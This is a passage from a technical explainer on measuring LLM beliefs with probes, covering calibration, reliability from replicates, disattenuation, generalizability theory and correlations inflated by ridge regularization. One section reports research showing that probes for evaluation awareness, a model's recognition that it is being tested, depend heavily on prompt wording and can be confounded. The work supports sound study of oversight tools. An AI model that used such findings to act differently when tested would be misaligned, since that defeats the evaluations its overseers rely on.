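This is one equation with two unknowns, s and e, which is similar to the identification problem in the car-ownership example. A probe that lowers its output by 0.16 for any sentence containing "not" would produce the same sum, and Levinstein and Herrmann's tests show that probes can be badly wrong on negated sentences. The check can therefore measure shrinkage only if the researcher has other reasons to think that the model is coherent and that the probe treats a sentence and its negation alike.

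### When the answer is miscalibrated

A probe can also disagree with a model's answers because the answers are wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model always answered YES, so it was right 50% of the time. A logistic probe on its activations was right 90% of the time on types of argument left out of the probe's training.

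Most of this apparently concealed knowledge was already present in the model's output scores. Before it answers, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO. The YES score minus the NO score, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero for every conclusion, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

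Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a single new threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, leaving out each type in turn. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, closing 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. The fitted threshold was a margin of about 2.9, which corresponds to a 95% probability of YES if YES and NO are the only options. An argument therefore counted as valid only when the model gave YES a probability above roughly 95%.

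Including four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC barely changed. Fitting a slope as well as a threshold, as Platt scaling does, did not improve accuracy further, though a slope would still matter for reading the margins as credences.

After correction, the model's answers still trailed the probe by about nine percentage points. Shifting the threshold cannot close this gap, because the probe also ranks the conclusions better. Its AUROC was higher by 0.076 for the smallest model, but only by 0.010 and 0.008 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe was right in 63% of those cases.

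Some faults in the answers are not calibration errors. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 85%, largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the prompt asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins could rank the conclusions in nearly the reverse order, which shifting the margins cannot correct.

Part of the probe's advantage may not reflect reasoning about the premises. With the premises removed, a probe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model still had an AUROC of 0.817, probably because many invalid conclusions sound implausible. When the invalid conclusions reused the words of valid ones in different roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. In another task, the model had to judge where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, and the wording gave no clue to the answer.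 The probe's AUROC there was only 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587, so the output scores contained much less of the information that the probe could read.

### What would count as the model's credence

Researchers disagree about what a model believes when its activations separate valid from invalid conclusions but it answers YES to all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a representation worth treating as a belief if it does well on all four of their criteria. They look inside the model because its behaviour is limited evidence. A language model has no clear preferences, and nobody can pay it for honest forecasts. Mendozza and Søgaard take their results to support the view that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Villuri and colleagues' probe does well on accuracy, but they did not change the activations to test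 whether the model uses the representation.

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from behaviour instead. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, the patient's true condition should not help predict the diagnosis once the stated probability is known. On one statistical test it did help, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though on a second measure the improvement in prediction ranged from none to 23%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change the result. They are also wary of treating supervised probes' outputs as beliefs, because the labels bring in information from outside the model.

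Their test works for any measure of belief, so a researcher could apply it to a probe's outputs. But a measure can fail the test just because it is noisy. If the probe's output is a noisy reading of the model's belief, the diagnosis, which follows from the belief itself, contains information about the patient that the output lacks. The models' stated probabilities were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when Yamin and colleagues repeated the same prompt.

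*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) allows for such noise by treating a belief as a hidden variable that any single output may reflect imperfectly. It tests whether models behave coherently when they screen for kidney disease, play the deception game Werewolf and forecast the results of social science experiments. It concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. On a behavioural view, there is at best weak evidence that the small model that always answers YES believes any of the conclusions are invalid. But the same model rejects about half of the conclusions when it is given the worked examples, which complicates this verdict.

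There may also be no single credence to recover. Dies and colleagues leave this open, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal, without one representation of belief. The evidence differs between models. When Yamin and colleagues told Llama-4 Scout how they would score its forecasts, its stated probabilities typically moved by about 0.22, more than twice as much as they varied between repeats of one prompt. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the shift was about 0.07, no larger than the variation between repeats. A researcher who fits a probe's scale to Llama-4 Scout's answers under one prompt therefore can't expect the corrected outputs to match the model's answers under another.

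## Estimating reliability from repeated seeds and prompts

Replicates, or repeated readings, separate signal from noise because the noise changes from one reading to the next and the belief does not. Suppose a researcher reads a model's estimates of car ownership in three towns twice:

| Town | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 46 | 40 |
| B | 56 | 44 | 50 |
| C | 54 | 66 | 60 |

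Three towns are enough to show the arithmetic, though far too few for a real estimate. Every reading lies 6 from its town's mean, so the six squared deviations sum to 216. Dividing by 3 (two readings minus one mean for each town) gives the mean square within towns, MSW = 72, which estimates the noise variance. The three means have a variance of 100. Multiplying this by the number of replicates, K = 2, gives the mean square between towns, MSB = 200. Because some noise remains in the means, MSB equals, on average, the noise variance plus K times the signal variance, so the estimated signal variance is (200 − 72)/2 = 64.

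The intraclass correlation turns these figures into a reliability:

one reading: (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) MSW) = 128/272 = 0.47

average of K readings: 1 − MSW/MSB = 0.64

The Spearman–Brown formula links the two. If one reading has reliability ρ, then

reliability of an average of K readings = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.47, two readings give 0.64 and ten would give 0.90.

Noise in a measurement increases its variance but not its covariance with other measurements, so it weakens correlations. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction, disattenuation, reverses this:

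true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose the two-reading averages, which have a reliability of 0.64, correlate at 0.24 with the model's decoded beliefs about household income, which have a reliability of 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.24/√(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. Because the correlation was computed from two-reading averages, the correction must use their reliability. The single-reading reliability of 0.47 would give 0.58, which is too high.

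### Correlations above 1

The formula can return impossible values because researchers have to estimate the reliabilities. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives an example from 488 schoolchildren who answered two questionnaires about their self-image. The scores correlated at 0.57 and had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. Moss's method, which allows for error in the correlation and both reliabilities, gives a 95% confidence set from 0.84 to 1. Treating the reliabilities as known gives 0.92 to 1, which is too narrow.

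Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found much worse failures. They studied scores for how difficult a training example is, not beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training images in 100 classes) several times with different random seeds. The two scores were the size of the prediction error early in training and how much the probability of the correct class fluctuated during training. Within each class of about 500 images, they averaged each score over two seeds, correlated the two averages and applied Spearman's formula. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes and reached about 24,000.

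Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06. An estimate is negative when MSW is larger than MSB, which easily happens by chance if the true reliability is low. A processing mistake can also make an estimate negative. In Lee's audit of test and questionnaire responses, 48 datasets at first had negative reliabilities, but 27 of these became positive once oppositely worded questions were scored in the same direction.

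Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected correlation is still infinite when the correlation is calculated from some seeds and the reliabilities from others, even if we count only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. Using separate seeds makes the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be arbitrarily close to zero. The square of the corrected correlation is inversely proportional to the estimated reliability. An estimate between 0.005 and 0.01 is about half as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.02, but it makes the square about twice as large. The two ranges therefore add about the same amount to the expected squared error, and so does the range produced by each further halving. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total is infinite.

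The proof doesn't require Gaussian noise, but the problem matters in practice only when there are few units and reliability is low. With many units, reliability estimates near zero become exponentially rare. Limiting corrected correlations to the range from −1 to 1 makes the error finite, but many of them then sit at exactly −1 or 1.

### Correcting only when both reliabilities are clear

Li and Ni propose gated disattenuation, which checks whether the data can support a correction before applying one. The figures below are for 50 units and three replicates.

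1. For each measurement, divide MSB by MSW. The ratio must exceed 1.36, which it would do only 10% of the time if the true reliability were zero. This is the same as requiring an estimated reliability above 0.26 for the three-replicate average.
2. If either measurement fails, report the observed correlation unchanged and state that the correction was declined.
3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, 1 − (1 − estimate)/1.39. With Gaussian noise of equal variance for every unit, the true reliability is at or below this bound 90% of the time.
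4. If the noise grows or shrinks strongly with the score, calculate another bound by resampling the units, and keep the larger of the two.
5. If the observed correlation averages a different number of replicates, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula. Then divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the bounds, and cut the result back to the range from −1 to 1 if necessary.

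Suppose the observed correlation is 0.20 and both estimated reliabilities are 0.4. Spearman's formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. The upper bound on each reliability is 0.57, so the gated correction gives 0.35. At this sample size, the gated correction multiplies a correlation by at most 2.12.

The method is designed to be conservative. Under the Gaussian assumptions, at least 80% of the time the corrected correlation is no larger in magnitude than it would be if the true reliabilities were used. This guarantee does not limit how far it might fall below the true correlation.

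Li and Ni tested the method in simulations where both three-replicate averages had a reliability of 0.2. The table gives mean squared errors against the true correlation.

| Units | True correlation | Uncorrected | Spearman's formula, cut to ±1 | Gated correction | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
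| 500 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 50 units, the gated correction mostly returns the uncorrected value, so it avoids the error that Spearman's formula adds but barely improves the estimate. With 500 units, it more than halves the error. The uncorrected error hardly falls as units are added because it is nearly all bias. With reliabilities of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 produces an observed correlation of about 0.08, so bias alone contributes about 0.32², or 0.10, to the squared error. When the true correlation is 0.8, declining to correct leaves a large error, and another method that Li and Ni tested had an error of 0.29.

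Li and Ni then applied the correction to all 50,000 images together. Two scores from the same training run share some of that run's noise, and here their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation with two seeds, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. They therefore took one score from one seed and the other score from another, and estimated the reliabilities from two further seeds. The correction raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. When they took both scores from the same seeds, the corrected correlation was 0.94.

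The figure of 0.88 depends on the assumptions that each score's noise averages zero for every image, that the two scores' errors are independent, and that the seeds are interchangeable. Using different seeds makes the errors independent. A different choice of seeds gave uncapped corrections from 0.89 to 0.98, so the methods roughly agree, but nobody knows the true correlation for these images.

### What counts as a replicate for a belief probe

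Li and Ni treat a feature of the set-up as a replicate if its settings are interchangeable and the result is reported without specifying one. Otherwise they report each setting separately, as they do for the number of solved examples in a prompt. On a science quiz, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results would hide the reversal. For a belief probe, the obvious candidates for replicates are a new random seed, a new training sample, another layer and a paraphrase.

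Changing the random seed often doesn't help estimate a probe's reliability. Ridge regression has exactly one solution for a given λ and set of examples, so refitting it with another seed gives the same weights and an estimated reliability of 1. Retraining the network with another seed does change the readings, but it also creates a different network, whose beliefs may really differ. Retraining is appropriate if the target is the average over networks, as it is for the difficulty scores, but not if the target is one particular network's beliefs.

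Refitting the probe on a new training sample reveals errors in its weights. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses this check on probes fitted to only 32 pairs of examples in 2,048 dimensions.

The study resamples the pairs 200 times, refits the probe each time and counts a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original is above 0.8. This test is lenient because each resample contains about 63% of the original pairs, so the refitted and original probes share many accidental correlations. Fitting probes to two separate halves of the data avoids this overlap. Comparing the probes' outputs is also better than comparing their directions, since nearly perpendicular probes gave almost the same outputs in Mess3.

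But training the probe on a new sample does not change the activations. In the car-ownership example, the probe reads a single coordinate, so two probes trained on different towns would give perfectly correlated outputs, even though the reliability of that coordinate is only 0.8.

Other layers are poor replicates for a similar reason. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so neighbouring layers share errors. Later layers may also contain information that earlier ones lack.

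A paraphrase produces new activations, and the results depend heavily on how much the wording changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) added openings such as "To be precise" to correct and incorrect answers. Its probe, trained on the original answers, still had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions, and its honesty probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Two versions of Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds gave nearly the same results in both conditions, so testing only across seeds would have made the probe look almost perfectly reliable.

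A paraphrase may also change the belief. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10. The number decoded from a late layer was 10 for two wordings and 8 for the other three. Treating the difference as noise and averaging over the wordings would give 8.8, which the model did not hold under any of them.

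Different wordings can also elicit the same belief on different scales. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers one hidden belief from a model's responses to 16 prompts, and gives each yes-or-no prompt its own slope and threshold. It finds that, for weaker models, different framings can reflect a shared belief but give different numbers. The intraclass correlation above would count this difference in scale as noise. The paper also finds that beliefs shift as a model reasons, so readings taken after separate stretches of reasoning may not be replicates either.

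### Generalizability theory

Replicates can differ in several ways at once, and generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each contributes. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated data. Three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, under four wordings of the instructions and five times per wording. The ratings vary for these reasons:

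| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
| Models rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Rankings depend on the combination of wording and model | 0.072 |
| Variation between repeated runs | 0.108 |

Repeating a run with the same wording and model measures only the last source of variance, so the other four count as signal and the reliability is 1.367/1.475 = 0.93. If any of the wordings and models would be acceptable, only the first source is signal, and the reliability of a single rating is 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. Averaging five runs raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raises it to 0.88. If a researcher wants the judgments of one particular model, differences between models are part of the signal, and the reliability of a single rating is about 0.84.

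Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To build such a probe, researchers take the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction, and they score each model by how well this direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, wrapped the same task text in each, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs.

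Whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of wordings used. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the reliability of a comparison based on one pair was 0.018.

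Reliability was low mainly because different wordings ranked the models differently. The interaction between models and wordings had 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between models and test items. Unlimited test items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models differed as much as published scores imply, about nine pairs of wordings would give a reliability of 0.8, but with the differences Noël measured, no number of pairs would reach that level.

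Technical details that papers often leave out also mattered. When Noël added 12 plausible implementations of the method to the analysis, differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

These figures are rough because they come from four models. In two other model families, differences between models accounted for 3.2% and 13.1% of the variance. The scores also compare models, whereas a belief probe usually compares towns or statements within one model. In the car ownership example, the corresponding problem is that a wording could raise the readings for some towns and lower them for others. Noël's results do not show how large that effect would be.

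The choice of replicate can greatly change the estimated reliability. Two directions built from the same wordings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. A researcher who used only new task texts as replicates would have concluded that the direction was almost perfectly reliable.

### Errors that every replicate shares

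Suppose a probe's readings have a variance of 100, of which 64 comes from the belief, 16 from how famous each town is, and 20 from noise that changes between replicates. Fame affects every replicate equally, so comparing replicates gives a reliability of 0.80, although the belief accounts for only 0.64 of the variance. If the belief has a true correlation of 0.5 with some noiseless quantity unrelated to fame, the observed correlation is 0.40, and correcting it by dividing by √0.80 raises it only to 0.45. If the other quantity also depends on fame, as a second probe's output might, the shared error can inflate the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

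*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which probes a model of chemical structures, refitted its probes on 100 resamples and found that nearly all the directions changed very little. It warns that this stability doesn't rule out confounding. In Noël's study, simple word counts separated the two kinds of test prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built from randomly flipped labels, which carried no information about evaluation, still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Adding replicates tested on the same prompts would not have exposed this problem.

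Finding a shared error requires a measurement without that error. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated model ratings but not into the human ones. The preference was not visible in the reliability figures, and the model and human ratings correlated at 0.88. Kishore detected it by regressing the difference between the two ratings on length, and found that the models added 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. A researcher could likewise regress the difference between a probe's readings and the model's own answers on fame, provided fame doesn't affect the answers in the same way.

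### Reliability of shrunken and unshrunken scores

The right reliability also depends on whether the scores are already shrunk toward the mean. Lee's audit of 889 datasets uses a different formula for each kind:

unshrunken scores: 1 − (average noise variance / variance of the scores)

shrunken scores: variance of the scores / (variance of the scores + average remaining variance)

The remaining variance is the uncertainty about the quantity once the score is known. In the car-ownership example, the unshrunken readings have a variance of 80 and a noise variance of 16, so their reliability is 1 − 16/80 = 0.8. The unpenalized probe's shrunken outputs have a variance of 51.2 and leave 12.8 of the quantity's variance unexplained, so their reliability is 51.2/64 = 0.8. Swapping the two formulas would give 0.75 for the shrunken outputs and 0.83 for the unshrunken readings.

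The two reliabilities differ when the noise is uneven. Suppose the noise variance is 16 for well-known towns and 192 for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. The unshrunken readings then have a reliability of 64/(64 + 104) = 0.38. Shrinking each reading according to its own noise would pull the obscure towns' readings much closer to the mean and raise the reliability to 0.53. Lee proves that, in a standard approximation, shrunken readings are never less reliable than unshrunken ones. Across the 889 datasets, the median reliability was 0.859 for shrunken scores and 0.801 for unshrunken ones, though part of that gap comes from differences in software and statistical models.

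Lee recommends the shrunken figure when later analysis also uses shrunken scores, and the unshrunken figure when it uses unadjusted individual scores, for example in a regression or against a cut-off. An ordinary linear probe falls between these cases because it shrinks its outputs but applies the same weights to every town, so it can't shrink obscure towns' scores more. Its reliability in the example with uneven noise is therefore 0.38, and a researcher who used 0.53 would correct its correlations too little.

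Rescaling a probe's outputs does not change their correlations, including the intraclass correlation. Shrunken outputs therefore still need disattenuation when a researcher correlates them with another measurement, even though they can already give the right slope when used as a predictor. Unlike rescaling, changing λ also changes the probe's direction. A stronger penalty usually makes the weights more similar across training samples, which raises the estimated reliability even if the new direction tracks the belief less well. The reliability used in a correction should therefore come from replicates fitted with the same λ as the probe.

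## Personality traits: when regularization inflates correlations

Disattenuation assumes that errors have weakened a correlation, but correlations between the outputs of ridge probes can be too strong. Hsu, Chou and Chen measured this inflation in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models predict personality.

Their data are the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires, which together have 114 questions and measure 16 traits, such as empathic concern, life satisfaction and loneliness. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in a prompt and asked a model to answer the other six as that student would. They did this with each questionnaire in turn, using 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

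In nine of the models, they also recorded the activations just before each answer and fitted ridge probes to predict the student's real answer, which was not in the prompt. A student's decoded score for each trait was the average of the decoded answers to two questions. Accuracy was modest. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the held-out outputs of probes fitted to whole trait scores correlated with the real scores at 0.29 on average.

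### A slope between two sets of correlations

Sixteen traits form 120 pairs, and each pair has one correlation among the students and another among the decoded scores. Suppose three pairs correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 among the students and at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60 among the decoded scores. Regressing the second set on the first gives a slope of 1.5, which we call the correlation slope. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure when models predicted 816 people's answers to nine questionnaires from their answers to a Big Five personality test. It reported a slope of 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 and called the effect structural amplification.

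Rescaling the outputs changes the calibration slope and the response slope, which compare readings with targets across people, but it doesn't change the correlation slope. A correlation slope above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the outputs are too extreme. Even heavily shrunken outputs can have a high correlation slope.

| Model | Slope, probe | Slope, model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
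| Llama 1B Instruct | 1.44 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 1.38 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 1.65 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.77 | 1.53 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.70 | 1.28 | 0.42 |

Across all nine models, the probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 and the slopes for the models' answers from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues call the gap between the two sets of slopes "readout attenuation". They use the term only as a label for the measured difference, not as a claim that a small model represents strong relationships between traits and loses them when producing its answer. They say their results don't identify the cause.

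Part of the gap arises because the models answer in whole numbers, while the probes' outputs are continuous. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the decoded answers, the average probe slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the 1.01 for the models' own answers. Shrinkage probably explains why rounding matters so much. If decoded answers on a five-point scale have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.3, about 83% of them round to 3, which removes most of the differences between students. The rounded slopes are therefore not a fair comparison either.

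### Why good predictions can exceed a slope of 1

The models' answers can have a slope above 1 even if the models don't exaggerate anything. Each of these correlations is between students' real scores on a trait in the prompt and the model's predicted scores on another trait. Suppose the two traits correlate at 0.3 among the students, and the best linear prediction of the second trait from the prompt correlates at 0.5 with the real scores on that trait. The prediction's errors are uncorrelated with anything in the prompt, so the predicted scores have the same covariance with the first trait as the real scores do. But the predicted scores have only half the standard deviation, so their correlation with the first trait is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

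Statisticians know this problem from filling in missing data. The textbook chapter *Ad-hoc solutions* predicts missing ozone readings from solar radiation. The predictions lie exactly on a line, so they correlate perfectly with solar radiation, and adding them to the real data raises the overall correlation from 0.35 to 0.39. The chapter calls this method "a recipe for false positive and spurious relations" and adds random noise to each prediction to restore the lost variation.

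Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the amplification occurs because the models filter out noise in people's questionnaire answers, such as lapses of attention. In support, they show that adding noise to a model's predictions lowers the slope from 1.55 to 1.12, but noise would have that effect under either explanation. They also selected 309 people who had not rushed their answers. Correlations in this group were only slightly stronger than in the full sample, with a slope of 1.08.

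Correcting the human correlations for noise in the questionnaires should bring the slope down to 1 if that noise is the whole explanation. Hsu and colleagues still got slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters when they made this correction using one reliability for each of the seven questionnaires. With separate reliabilities for the 16 traits, the slopes were only 0.62 to 0.92. They distrust these lower figures because four of the traits are measured with two questions each and have estimated reliabilities of 0.30 to 0.60, low enough to inflate the corrected human correlations. When they restricted the analysis to traits with reliabilities of at least 0.80, the slopes were 1.22 to 1.36, though only ten pairs of traits remained.

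### The synthetic control

To find out how much of the probe slopes came from the method, Hsu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known correlations. They generated 16 trait scores for each of 272 simulated people, with the same correlations as the real students' scores. They multiplied these scores by a random matrix to produce artificial activations with 896 to 5,120 dimensions, as in the real models, and added equal noise in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.1 to 10. They ran the ridge pipeline 400 times, using 20 random seeds for each combination of dimension and signal-to-noise ratio.

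A perfect method would return a slope of 1 in every run.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Slope, 896 dimensions | Slope, 4,096 dimensions | Slope, 5,120 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The slopes were near 1 when the signal was strong and about 1.5 when it was weak. In every setting, the recovered set of correlations had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the planted set. Recovering which traits go together is therefore not evidence that the strengths are right.

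A second control varied the quality of the questionnaires instead. With three to seven questions per trait and reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.85, the slope ranged from 1.17 to 1.43. The real probes used two questions per trait, fewer than any setting in this control.

Hsu and colleagues then used the simulated slopes to estimate a baseline for each real model. This required a signal-to-noise ratio, which they calculated as ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is a reliability. The baselines ranged from 1.11 for Qwen 14B Instruct to 1.48 for Qwen 3B Instruct. They subtracted these baselines from the probe slopes, so an adjusted slope of zero means that the method alone would account for the whole probe slope. The adjusted slopes ranged from −0.09 to +0.66, with an average of +0.27.

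The paper describes this adjustment as approximate because ρ comes from a different analysis. For each trait, that analysis subtracted the average activations under prompts with the lowest possible answers from those under prompts with the highest. ρ measures how reproducible these differences are, not how noisy the ridge probes are. A matched correction would need the reliability of the probes' own outputs.

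The adjusted slopes correlated with the slopes of the models' answers at 0.88, down from 0.91 before the adjustment. This is weaker support than it appears, because subtracting the baselines helps to preserve the association. The reliability ρ tends to be low in small models, which gives them high baselines, and small models also have the lowest slopes for their answers.

### How two outputs become too alike

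The paper reports the inflation, but the only explanation it gives is a remark that heavier regularization leads to more "information sharing across items". The following example is an inference about how the inflation could happen.

Suppose two traits, peace of mind and life satisfaction, each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3. We can replace the two scores with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which have variances of 1.3 and 0.7. Suppose one activation coordinate carries the sum and another the difference, each with independent noise of variance 1.

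The best linear prediction multiplies the first coordinate by 1.3/2.3 = 0.57 and the second by 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, because the sum stands out more clearly from the noise. The predicted sum then has a variance of 0.73 and the predicted difference 0.29. Converting back to the two traits, the correlation between the outputs is

(0.73 − 0.29) / (0.73 + 0.29) = 0.44

| Reading | Weight on the sum | Weight on the difference | Correlation between outputs |
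|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | – | – | 0.30 |
| Unshrunk activations | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Best linear prediction | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The same activations give a correlation that is too low without shrinkage and too high with it. Noise in the sum of the traits moves both outputs in the same direction, and noise in the difference moves them in opposite directions. With equal weights, the two effects cancel. The ridge penalty gives more weight to the sum, so the outputs share errors and each contains some of the other trait. As λ grows, the weights become more unequal and the correlation approaches 0.65. If the traits were uncorrelated, the sum and the difference would have equal variances and the outputs would be uncorrelated too. This would explain why the method preserved the pattern of correlations while exaggerating their size.

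The example is simpler than real probes. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the correlation slope rose from 0.98 at λ = 0.01 to 1.81 at λ = 100, as expected from the example, but then fell to 0.44 at λ = 10,000. Hsu and colleagues attribute the fall to weights shrinking to zero, but uniform shrinkage alone would leave the slope unchanged. The outputs may have come from five separate fits, each with its own constant, and differences between these constants may dominate when the weights are tiny. The activations for different questions also came from separate prompts, so their shared errors come mainly from the student's answers that the prompts have in common.

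Inflated correlations appeared before language-model probes existed. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, used ridge regression to predict the Big Five traits from Facebook posts. In 4,824 users outside the training data, correlations between different traits averaged 0.29 in absolute value for the predictions and 0.19 for the users' own questionnaires.

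### Why disattenuation makes it worse

The standard correction works for the unshrunk readings in the example. Their reliability is 0.5, so the corrected correlation is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, which is the true value. For the best linear predictions, two readings with fresh noise would correlate at 0.522, so the same correction gives 0.437/0.522 = 0.84. This increases the overestimate from 0.14 to 0.54.

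Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive the correction for measurements with shared errors:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(product of the reliabilities) − shared error

The usual formula omits the shared error term, which is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of the signals' standard deviations. In the example this term is 0.28, so the corrected correlation is 0.84 − 0.28 = 0.56. That is the correct correlation between the two outputs without noise, but it is still almost twice the correlation between the traits. The remaining inflation comes from the unequal weights, which make each output a mixture of both traits, so correcting for noise cannot remove it.

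Adding noise to the outputs, as researchers do when filling in missing data, doesn't help recover the model's beliefs either. To restore the correlations between traits, a researcher would have to add each student's prediction error on every trait to the output for that trait. The sums would be the student's real scores, so the correlations would be the human ones whatever the model believed.

### A simulation to run before correcting

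A researcher can find out how much a particular probe inflates correlations by building a closer version of the synthetic control.

1. Generate trait scores with known correlations for as many people as in the real data. Use the human correlations first, then stronger and weaker versions of them.
2. Turn the scores into artificial activations with the same number of dimensions as the real ones and a similar spread of variance across directions. Equal noise in every direction is a poor match for most networks.
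3. Adjust the noise until the probes' held-out accuracy and reliability match those of the real probes. This replaces the borrowed reliability that made the published adjustment approximate.
4. Run the whole pipeline with the same choice of λ, number of questions, rounding and division into training and test data. Repeat it with many seeds.
5. Compare the real slope with the simulated ones. If it falls within the range for the human correlations, the probe gives no evidence of amplification.

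If the observed slope is higher than the baseline, comparing it with the slopes from the stronger versions gives an estimate of the true slope. Suppose planted slopes of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 return 1.45, 1.60 and 1.70. An observed slope of 1.70 then points to a true slope of 1.4. Subtracting the baseline of 1.45 and adding the difference to 1.0 would give only 1.25. This estimate is too low because correlations can't exceed 1, so the returned slope rises more slowly as the planted correlations get stronger.

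The simulation should also limit the artificial activations to what the prompt contains. In the published control, the activations carried all 16 traits, but a real prompt contains one questionnaire. In the extreme case where the activations carried only a student's total loneliness score, every decoded trait would be a multiple of that score, and every correlation between them would be 1 or −1.

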